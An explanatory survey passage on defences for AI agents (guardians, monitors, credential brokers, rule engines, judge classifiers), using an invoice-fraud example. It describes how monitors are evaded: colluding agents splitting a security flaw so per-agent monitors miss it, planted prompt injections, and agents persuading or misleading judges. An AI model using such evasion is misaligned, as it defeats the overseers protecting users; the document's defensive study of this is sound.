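Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a guardian in *ORBIT*, a framework for safety experiments on groups of agents. The guardian kept everything each agent had written and judged each new message or tool call against that history. They compared it with a monitor that had no memory and received one message or call at a time. Both used the same small judge model, GPT-5 Nano, which scored suspicion from 0 to 1 and blocked anything at 0.5 or above.

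In the main coding test, several GPT-5.4 agents fixed different faults in one shared codebase. In some runs, the experimenters told one agent to insert a security flaw alongside its real work. In others, two agents each made a change that was harmless alone but created a security flaw when combined with the other. Each figure below comes from 50 runs.

| | No defence | One-message monitor | History-aware guardian |
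|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, one compromised agent | 72% | 12% | 12% |
| Attack success, two colluding agents | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| False blocks during ordinary work | 0 | 27 | 31 |

Memory made no measurable difference. With 50 runs, the true rate behind the 34% could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%, so the guardian was not detectably worse than the monitor on collusion and may be modestly better. The result was similar in a browser test with Qwen3-235B, the most easily misused model, whose rate of carrying out harmful requests fell from 36% to 10% with the monitor and 9% with the guardian.

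The guardian failed against collusion largely because it kept a separate history for each agent, so it never saw both halves of the flaw together. In the invoice case, this would be like reading years of the banking agent's records without ever opening the email. The result is good evidence against relying on longer individual histories, but it doesn't show whether a combined record would have helped. A stronger judge model might also have made better use of the history.

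The comparison also can't show how much exposure a memory adds, because these experiments did not include planted text. The attacks followed fixed templates, and Hagag and colleagues think this probably makes the defences look better than they are.

### Custody of credentials

A guardian has to prevent agents from acting without it, however much it reads. An agent that knows the user's bank password can log in over any route the layer's builders forgot to close. If the layer holds the password instead, a forgotten route is far less dangerous, because the agent cannot log in on its own.

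Many agents do hold such secrets. A bearer secret is a key that works for whoever presents it, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) argues that agents now get the worst kind, with broad powers and no protection against copying. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software lacks standard practices for protecting secrets. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined the default settings of four widely used systems for building or connecting agents. Three had no built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its permissions, and the fourth, MCP, had partial limits.

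They propose a broker, a trusted program between the agents and their tools. For the invoice, it could work like this:

1. The user authorises the broker to let agents pay bills.
2. The broker gives the banking agent a digital token that permits one payment of up to £1,900, to the firm's recorded account, within the next ten minutes.
3. The token works only for that agent, so a thief who copies it cannot use it from elsewhere.
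4. If the banking agent passes the job to a helper, the broker issues the helper a new token, which can be narrower than the original but never wider.
5. When a payment request arrives, the broker checks it against the token before letting it through.

The broker can also use the real password or key on the agent's behalf, so that the agent never holds it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype that does this on the user's own machine. Commercial systems do something similar. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that the company's hosted agents run code in a sandbox kept away from the credentials. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes one partner's version, in which a firewall adds the credentials as a request leaves the sandbox.

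Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases of a hijacked helper in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. With an ordinary shared key, the helper could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. Both researchers work for a company that sells such controls. The reduction also follows almost directly from the design, because the broker grants permission only for the assigned task. An attacker who could impersonate the helper could still use its stolen token.

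The difficult part is deciding what each permission should include. A token that names the firm's recorded account stops the fraudulent payment without any judge model, because it doesn't cover the new account. It would also stop a payment if the firm really had changed banks, until the user approved the new details. A token for "invoices up to £2,000" would let the fraud through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can prove it holds the right key without proving that it is using the key for an authorised purpose. *Agent Authenticator* would have a person sign the terms of each permission and keep the keys in hardware, so a hijacked agent could not gain broader powers through persuasion.

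Consumer services may not support narrow permissions. Chrome's model cannot directly access the user's stored passwords, and Chrome asks the user before using one to sign in to a site. After sign-in, though, the site will usually let the model do anything the user could. A token for a single payment requires a bank that recognises such tokens, or a broker that controls every request to the bank. The broker is also an attractive target, because a thief who took its keys could act for every agent at once.

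### The privacy cost of a central record

A layer that decrypts traffic, as NVIDIA's Sentry does, can read the user's bank balance, medical letters, and messages from friends who never agreed to have them read. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and that description applies even to a monitor that works entirely in the user's interest.

Keeping the information adds to the risk. The session log in Anthropic's hosted agents contains every model call, tool call and result, so a developer can reconstruct a whole run. After a fraud, such a log would be extremely useful to the user, but it would be just as useful to a thief, or to an opponent in a lawsuit who obtained it by court order. Someone whose agents run 30 errands a day, with ten tool calls each, would accumulate about 110,000 entries a year.

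A guardian's refusal can reveal private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which a user's private setting determines whether the agent has a certain internal tool. An attacker sends an email that prompts the agent to call that tool. If an error message or security log shows the attacker which tool the guardian refused, the attacker learns the setting. A guardian should therefore give outsiders the same uninformative error for everything it blocks and keep its security log away from the agents.

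Processing the record locally avoids sending it to a company. A broker needs so little computing power that it can run on a laptop, but a good judge model may not. Among the judges that Caldwell and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-35B is probably small enough for a powerful home computer. When given the user's request and the proposed call, it missed 20% of violations, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4.8. A user could miss fewer violations by checking most actions locally and sending only the doubtful ones to a larger model, although those may well be the most private.

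Redaction removes sensitive details before the layer stores a record or sends it elsewhere. The invoice check can establish whether two account numbers match without storing either one. The layer could instead keep a fingerprint of each number, a code calculated from the number and a secret key. Without the secret key, a computer could recover the number by trying all 100 million possibilities for a given branch, since a British account number has only eight digits. Redaction works less well for the email, because removing the names and amounts might also remove the signs of fraud.

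Short retention limits how much a thief can take, but a rule that deletes everything after 30 days would erase the firm's old account number before the next quarterly invoice. Setting the period by type of information makes more sense. The layer might keep the list of known payees for years and the text of emails for a week. For an agent's long-term notes, it could keep the record of each note's origin and delete the source text much sooner.

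The layer could combine facts without building one large archive if it kept mail, shopping and banking records in separate logs under different keys and retrieved only what each check requires. To check the invoice, it would need the source of the new account number from the mail log and the status of the order from the shopping log. A thief with one key could then read only one log. But the component that runs the checks can still query all three, so separating the logs protects the user only if something also limits how many queries that component can make and what they return.

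## Rules that a program can check

Once the layer has retrieved the source of the new account number and the status of the order, it has to decide whether to allow the payment. The most predictable method is to apply fixed rules, because the same facts always produce the same verdict. An ordinary program can do this without an AI model. It gathers facts about the proposed tool call, compares them with the conditions in each rule, and returns a verdict such as "allow" or "deny".

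### Permissions based on attributes

The simplest rules apply to a single call and depend on the properties of the agent, the tool and the data. Security engineers call this attribute-based access control. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small client and a central server to apply it to agents. The client intercepts each tool call inside the agent's software and sends the details to the server, which holds the rules for many agents. The server makes the decision and the client enforces it.

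A rule can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool's attributes, the call's arguments and destination, and earlier events in the session. For the invoice, an operator might write: "If a banking agent uses a tool that moves money, and the amount is over £1,000, send the call for review." The server would apply it in three steps:

1. It collects the facts: the agent's role is banking, the tool moves money, and the amount is £1,900.
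2. It compares them with the rule and finds that every condition holds.
3. It returns "review", which holds the payment for a person. AgentGuard's other verdicts are "allow" and "deny".

Several rules may match the same call, so the engine also needs a way to combine them. *Temporal policies*, part of Amazon Web Services' documentation for its agent platform, describes a common convention in which the engine allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. A forgotten permission therefore causes a false block instead of a miss, and nobody can cancel a prohibition by adding a permission elsewhere.

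Luo and colleagues report no measurements, so their work shows how to build such a system but not how well it protects anyone. The client also runs inside the agent's software, so it has the same weaknesses as any hook in the harness.

The £1,000 rule is a poor defence against the invoice fraud. It would hold a genuine £1,900 payment to a firm the user has paid for years but let a fraudulent £900 payment through. The invoice is suspicious because of where the account number came from, and the payment call doesn't contain that information.

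### Rules about the order of actions

AgentSpec, a rule language from 2025, lets developers pair a trigger, such as a call to a payment tool, with a condition to test and a response. According to Luo and colleagues, it works well for judging the current call, but developers have to write a lot of code by hand for anything more specific.

Agent-C is built to enforce rules about the sequence of an agent's actions (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, December 2025). In the paper's example, a shop's "before" rule lets its agent call the tool that fetches an order only if the agent has already called the tool that looks up the customer, and only if that customer owns the order.

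Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of every tool call with its inputs, output and relevant facts from the tool's database. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the end of the trace and passes the extended trace to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If the extended trace breaks a rule, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

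Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace so far complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. An empty trace breaks no "before" rule, so the agent can never break one later. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data during the check. This is a reasonable assumption for one agent but harder to ensure for several. For example, the shopping agent could cancel an order between the banking agent's check and its payment.

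The tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in simulated customer service. These are the results for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B:

| Safeguard | Retail runs that followed the policy | Retail tasks completed within the policy | Average time per task, retail and airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard, a judge model | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
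| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

The 100% score follows almost entirely from the design, because the researchers graded the agent on the same policy that Agent-C enforced. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, though it counts only tasks in which the agent also followed the policy. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with this model, at 38.7% against 35.8%. Tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no safeguard, which hardly matters for paying a bill but would annoy a customer waiting in a chat window.

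The researchers also wrote 17 retail scenarios in which a customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. In one scenario, a customer insists on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order. The model tried to issue the PayPal refund, although its instructions explicitly prohibited this. Newer models may break such rules less often, but Agent-C's guarantee doesn't depend on the model. But the refund rule protects the shop from its customer, so a guardian that works for the user would need different rules.

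### Rules that follow the data

Agent-C relies on knowing what each tool does. This is difficult when an agent can run commands on a computer, because one short command may start a script that reads, changes and uploads hundreds of files.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) runs each command on a trial basis. It gives the command a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds anything the command tries to send over the network. It then translates what happened into basic actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks those against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

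Every file has a sensitivity label, and the label travels with the data. One of the rules, slightly simplified, is:

upload(file, site) is allowed only if label(file) = Public

In the researchers' example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and then tries to upload it again. Tether allows the first upload. The copy changes the report's label to Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload, even though the two upload commands are identical. An engine that checks each request separately, like OpenShell's, could not tell them apart.

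Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that seven properties of the policy hold for runs of any length. For example, data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context, and no data reaches a site on the blocked list. These proofs cover the policy and the basic actions, but not the translation from real commands into those actions. The researchers tested the translation with random workflows and an adversarial agent, and fixed the gaps they found.

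They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and 4.7% of the 1,590 harmless ones. Auto Mode, the judge model in Claude Code, blocked 91.6% of the attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. When it also received Tether's policy, it blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs but only 89.2% of the attacks.

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could model every action. On the two benchmarks, 28.2% and 22.1% of runs required understanding content, which no monitor of this kind can do. The 4.7% would probably be higher on new tasks, because the researchers refined their policy using traces from the benchmarks. They replayed old runs instead of letting agents respond to a block, so they have no figure for task success. They also don't report the delay per action, only that the tracing tool slowed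 their experiments significantly.

### A rule for the invoice

A rule against the invoice fraud can be short: no agent may pay an account that first appeared in an incoming message until the user has confirmed that account through another channel. In logical notation:

∀a ∀t: Pay(a, t) ∧ FromMessage(a) → ∃s < t: Confirmed(a, s)

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and ∃ means "there is". If an agent pays any account a at any time t, and a first appeared in an incoming message, the user must have confirmed a through another channel at some earlier time s.

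In the blocked run, nobody confirms the account:

1. At 09:02 the mail agent reads the invoice. The layer records that the account ending 4471 first appeared in an incoming message, so FromMessage(4471) is true.
2. At 09:03 the mail agent passes the details to the banking agent. This doesn't change the account's origin, because the layer keeps the first appearance.
3. At 09:04 the banking agent requests a payment of £1,900 to 4471. The left side of the rule holds, the record contains no confirmation, and the decision point denies the payment.

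The permitted run begins with the same events, but this time the firm really has changed banks:

1. At 11:30 the user phones the firm on a number from an old invoice, then approves the account in the guardian's own app. The layer records Confirmed(4471, 11:30).
2. At 11:32 the banking agent requests the payment again. The confirmation came two minutes earlier, so the payment satisfies the rule and goes through unless another rule forbids it.

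The refusal at 09:04 works better if it includes a reason. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a checker that returns advice with each blocked call, such as the step the agent has to take first. The banking agent could then request the confirmation instead of retrying the payment another way.

The rule can fail if the facts it relies on are missing or wrong. If the layer has no record of where an account number came from, FromMessage is false and the payment passes. A cautious design would therefore treat a number of unknown origin as if it came from an incoming message. The layer also has to recognise "0000 4471" and "00004471" as the same number.

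The source of the confirmation matters even more. Kamath and colleagues recorded the user's approval through one of the agent's own tools, which was enough for an experiment. But a hijacked banking agent could use such a tool to record an approval the user never gave. For real payments, the guardian's app should write the confirmation directly to a record that no agent can edit.

The same applies to the account's origin. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker's text could defeat a simple origin check in at least 94% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each origin to the specific lookup that produced it stopped this without adding false blocks.

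Commercial products already support rules of this type. An example rule from AWS, written in Dogwood, its language for rules about past events, permits a transfer only if the agent looked up the receiving account's balance within the past hour. A bank normally shows customers only their own balances, so this rule would probably limit transfers to the user's own accounts. That would stop the fraud, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice.

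A rule that depends on past events also needs an up-to-date record of them. Two payments of £600 could both pass a daily limit of £1,000 if the engine checked each before it had recorded the other.

### Predicting an unsafe state

The payment rule takes effect only when the agent requests the payment. The layer can still hold the payment at that point, but a rule that takes effect this late can't help a car that is already unable to brake in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the chance that an agent will later reach an unsafe state.

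ProbGuard starts with a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts the transitions from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In one example, 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives 16.85%. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that those absent from the recordings don't get a probability of zero.

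The resulting model is a Markov chain, where the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a banking agent has a new, unconfirmed account number. At each step it has a 70% chance of getting the user's confirmation, a 10% chance of paying without it, and a 20% chance of doing neither. The chance that it eventually pays without confirmation is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%, so its chance of staying safe is 87.5%. A monitor would intervene now if it required at least 90%, but not if it required only 70%.

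Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household robots and simulated driving, so their results provide no direct evidence about payments or email. Without a monitor, the household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. With a 90% threshold, warning the agent reduced unsafe runs to 14.1% and completed tasks to 47.7%, while stopping it reduced unsafe runs to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%.

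In driving, a 30% threshold provided up to 15.8 seconds of warning without false alarms. A 70% threshold extended the longest warning to 38.7 seconds but raised an alarm in every safe scenario. The monitor added less than 50 milliseconds per decision for the household agent, using probabilities calculated in advance, and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

These delays are small enough for almost any agent, but the predictions are less reliable than the rules. Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 recorded runs, but calculated that even the weaker of two statistical guarantees requires at least 185. The predictions also depend heavily on the choice of states. If the states leave out where an account number came from, the model gives a fraudulent payment and a genuine one the same risk. Probabilities learned from ordinary runs are also a poor guide to how a hijacked agent will behave.

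### Cases the author did not foresee

The payment rule covers new accounts that arrive in messages, so it would not stop a fraudster from sending an inflated bill in the name of a supplier the user already pays. The fraudster would gain little, though, unless they controlled the supplier's account. More seriously, the rule would not stop a planted instruction that gets the shopping agent to buy gift cards and email the codes to a stranger. Someone could write a rule against this too, but only if they anticipated the attack.

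Tether has a similar gap. If an agent is allowed to edit a program and inserts a malicious change, it has written to a permitted file and sent nothing. The harm comes from what the changed code does, which a rule about files and destinations does not cover.

Even a case that a rule's author foresaw can slip through if the monitor mislabels the action. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tool calls into types by keywords in their names, and used "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. The monitor therefore counted calls to tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals, because "Slack" contains "ack", and this presumably let some attacks through. Fixing this and a related error raised the share of successful attacks that the rules caught from 61.6% to 70.1%.

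One partial remedy is to have a model check the conditions a program can't. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language in which a program checks the order and arguments of the calls, while a narrow AI classifier checks conditions written in plain language, such as whether an email is about work. A rule that uses the classifier is only as reliable as the classifier. Models that judge the whole action can handle more unforeseen cases, but they are less predictable.

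### Blocked work and upkeep

Strict rules can stop a lot of useful work. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to recorded runs, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment or deletion. In banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. These false alarms occurred mostly because the recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every payment. A guardian that records approvals should raise far fewer false alarms, but one that loses those records would raise about as many as in this test.

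Even at Tether's false-block rate of 4.7%, someone whose agents run 30 errands a day would get about 1.4 false blocks a day. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, there would be about 47 false blocks for every correct one, and the user might well start approving everything. However, 50 of Tether's 74 false blocks involved unrequested changes to protected files, so a careful user might have wanted to know about many of them.

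Blocking an action doesn't always stop an agent from completing its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few simple checks on tool arguments and database records can raise task success by stopping errors that would have made the rest of the task impossible. In the Agent-C results, an agent that had to identify the customer first also completed more tasks.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Tether's policy for coding agents has 24 rules, plus long lists of permitted files and sites. Sistla and colleagues point out that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux. A household guardian would need less detail about files, but someone would have to check its rules whenever a bank or shop changed its tools. If the bank added a "request to pay" feature, the payment rule would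 not cover it until someone classified it as a payment.

AI can do much of the work of writing the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft the retail rules from the shop's plain-language policy, and the drafts scored the same as the hand-written rules in a test with a smaller model. AWS also lets operators describe a rule in plain language and observe its effects in a log-only mode before enforcing it.

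Most users could not check such a draft, and the program would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. If the draft of the payment rule omitted "through another channel", a reply to the fraudster's email could count as confirmation. Showing users a few examples of what the rule would block and allow is probably a better check than showing them the notation.

### Decisions that nobody can argue with

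The main reply to these objections is that a fixed rule gives the same result every time for the same input, and persuasion cannot change it. The customer who wanted the PayPal refund planned to call the refusal unacceptable and threaten to complain. That might influence a model, but the refund rule compares two payment methods, so complaints don't affect it. Auto Mode, by contrast, could give different verdicts on the same run, and sometimes allowed requests to sites outside the permitted list even when it had the list.

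Repeatability also makes rules easier to improve. When a rule wrongly blocks a payment, the operator can find the condition responsible, change it, and rerun old cases to check for side effects. Changing a judge model's instructions may fix one case but alter its verdict on others for no obvious reason. AWS argues that controls on agents can scale only if the policies are easier for people to reason about than the agents' behaviour.

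These advantages are worth some false blocks for an action like a payment to a new account, where a few reliable facts are enough to decide most cases and a mistake is expensive. They are worth much less when the facts are vague, as with the tone of an email.

Attackers can benefit from repeatability too. A fraud that gets past the payment rule once will get past it whenever the facts are the same, for every user whose guardian applies that rule. The maker can close the gap for all of these users with one correction, but only if somebody notices the fraud.

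## Judging actions with a second AI model

Some decisions about whether to allow an action depend on what the user meant. If a user asks an agent to tidy up a photo library, no stored fact determines whether the agent may delete 400 blurred pictures. A judge model can assess the request and the action together, including combinations that nobody wrote a rule for.

GuardAgent (2024), an early research system, stayed close to fixed rules by using a language model to turn safety requirements into a short program, which then checked another agent's actions. In auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026 for its coding agent Claude Code, a model judges the actions itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026. It replaces the user's approval when an agent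 asks to go beyond its sandbox.

### What Claude Code's judge reads

Many tool calls never reach the judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review the edits later in version history. Claude Code also applies the user's own rules for particular commands, but it ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

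The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes two things from the record first:

- It removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might assert that a file is its own when it isn't.
- It removes the results of tool calls, much as Chrome withholds web pages from its critic, because planted instructions usually arrive in them.

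Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a test set of overreaching actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had plainly asked for.

Because the classifier sees only a reduced record, it often can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. In the invoice example, such a judge would see "pay this month's invoices" and a request to pay £1,900 to an account, but not the email that supplied the account number.

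Later versions safely give the classifier some of the missing facts. According to Anthropic's current documentation, when a command might discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs its own check of the project for such work and passes the result to the classifier. Because the result comes from a program, the agent can't influence how it is worded. A payment guardian could similarly inform its judge model that the user has never paid this account before.

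### Blocks, exceptions and consent

The classifier works from rules in plain language. The March version had more than twenty default blocks, covering actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging, running code from untrusted sources and changing systems that other people share. Anthropic's configuration guide sets out how the rules combine:

1. Hard blocks always apply. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders.
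2. Soft blocks cover destructive or risky actions, such as overwriting a project's shared history (a "force push").
3. Exceptions lift a soft block for routine work, such as installing software that the project already lists.
4. The user's explicit consent lifts any remaining soft block.

The standard for consent is strict. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action, so the agent can't reuse it the next day.

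The classifier also takes into account a prohibition such as "don't push" until the user lifts it. However, Claude Code keeps the prohibition only in the conversation, so the harness may drop it when shortening a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which a program applies before the classifier runs.

Judge models can be misled, and Anthropic describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". The configuration guide calls hard blocks "unconditional security boundaries", meaning that neither consent nor an exception can lift them, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls under the block.

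The consent standard would probably stop the invoice fraud. The user asked the agent to pay invoices but never named the new account, and Anthropic's template treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised. But "pay this month's invoices" doesn't name the electricity company's account either, so a judge that applied the standard strictly would hold that payment too and be nearly useless for paying bills. If the standard were relaxed, the judge would need some other way to detect the new account.

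### The fast stage and the reasoning stage

The classifier checks an action in up to two stages. In the fast stage, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same record again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer is final. The model can reuse most of its earlier processing, so the second stage adds little computation beyond the reasoning itself.

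Anthropic tested the design in March 2026 on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can cancel blocks but not add them. This can reduce false blocks, but it can also increase misses. The gain depends on how well the reasoning distinguishes harmless actions from overreaching ones. The figures imply that it released about 95% of the flagged actions that were harmless and about 11% of those that were overreaching.

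In most of those wrongful releases that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might have taken a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a force push. A model that reasons at length may have more chances to find something that resembles permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

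The 17% corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

### Rare harms and false alarms

A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but most of the actions that the layer stops may still be harmless. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and suppose the March rates apply:

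| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions stopped, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.1% | 17% |

With both stages, the layer stops about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six is correct. The judge correctly classifies 99.6% of harmless actions, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, about one block in 49 would be correct. If 100 in 10,000 were harmful, about two thirds of blocks would be correct.

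At these rates, someone whose agents make 300 tool calls a day would see about 1.2 false blocks a day, close to the 1.4 estimated for Tether. If 1 call in 1,000 were harmful, the layer would also miss a harmful call about every three weeks. Both estimates assume that rates measured on software engineers also apply to household errands, which nobody has tested.

The table also shows that the reasoning stage lets through about one more harmful action but avoids about 809 false blocks. That is a good tradeoff unless one missed harmful action is worse than roughly 780 false blocks, which depends on the action.

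### The blocking threshold

The same comparison applies to a single action. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, C the loss from wrongly blocking it, and L the loss from wrongly allowing it.

- If the layer blocks the action, it does unnecessary damage only if the action was harmless. The expected cost is (1 − p)C.
- If the layer allows the action, there is a loss only if the action was harmful. The expected cost is pL.

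Blocking is better when (1 − p)C < pL. Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + L), so the layer should block when:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose wrongly holding the £1,900 payment costs the user £10 in time and late fees, and the whole sum is lost if the invoice is fraudulent. The layer should then hold the payment if the chance of fraud is above 10 / 1,910, or about 0.5%, so it should hold even a payment that is 99% likely to be genuine. If the risk is that an agent puts a file in the wrong folder, the mistake could do about as much harm as a false block, and the threshold would be about 50%.

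If the suspicion scores in ORBIT were probabilities, the guardian's cut-off of 0.5 would suit only actions where allowing a bad one does no more harm than blocking a good one. It would be much too high for a payment to a stranger or an insecure change to a shared program.

The threshold also shows when to trust the reasoning stage. In the example with 10 harmful actions in 10,000, the reasoning stage releases about 810 flagged actions, of which about one is harmful. That probability of 0.13% is below the 0.5% threshold for the invoice, so releasing the payment would be sensible if the judge had no other grounds for suspicion. For a £20,000 house deposit with the same £10 cost of delay, the threshold is 0.05%, so the layer should hold any transfer the fast stage flags, even if the reasoning stage would clear it. A guardian could therefore skip the reasoning stage for the most expensive actions.

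In practice, the inputs are hard to obtain. A judge's score can be treated as a probability only after someone has compared many scores with what happened, and 52 harmful examples are too few for that. Some losses, such as a leaked medical letter, have no obvious price. C also varies, because the tenth false block in a day may annoy a user enough to turn the guardian off. Even so, a rough estimate is enough to show that the deposit and the misplaced file need very different thresholds.

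### Later results for auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports three newer tests. In one, the evaluator Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the project, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had held back some of the attacks, so the improvement was not limited to known examples.

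In another test, the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models with auto mode on. But even with all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test shows little about what auto mode added.

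The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and published it shortly after OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review.

Auto mode also blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands in a study that compared it with human reviewers. All these tests used different actions from the March sets, so they don't show whether the 17% has fallen. Auto mode's false-block rate was 9.7% in Tether's test, far above 0.4%, partly because that test counted a whole run as falsely blocked if even one of its many actions was.

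### Requests that leave out their limits

At launch, Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Independent researchers have since found much higher miss rates on such requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear goal but unclear limits, such as a request to clean up old files that didn't say whose. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

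Part of the gap arose because the classifier doesn't review file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose difficult requests.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why judges fail on these requests. In November, they ran the same 128 tasks with three coding agents and recorded what each product's judge decided. Claude Code's judge blocked 11 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and 19 of 52 permitted ones, rates too similar to show that it could tell the two kinds apart.

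The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain user and project. They had the judges assess the same actions again, with and without that sentence:

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
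| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original requests made it nearly impossible to judge whether an action went too far. Of the 143 actions that did, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A judge can't enforce a limit that nobody has mentioned, so the high miss rates are due more to the requests than to the models. But people do talk to assistants this way, so a guardian for ordinary users will receive many such requests.

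Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When all three repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an action outside the scope in 384 runs. A guardian that asked "Only your own files?" before the work began might prevent more harm than a better judge would catch afterwards. This is the optimistic case, because the limits came from the benchmark's answer key and real users would forget some of them.

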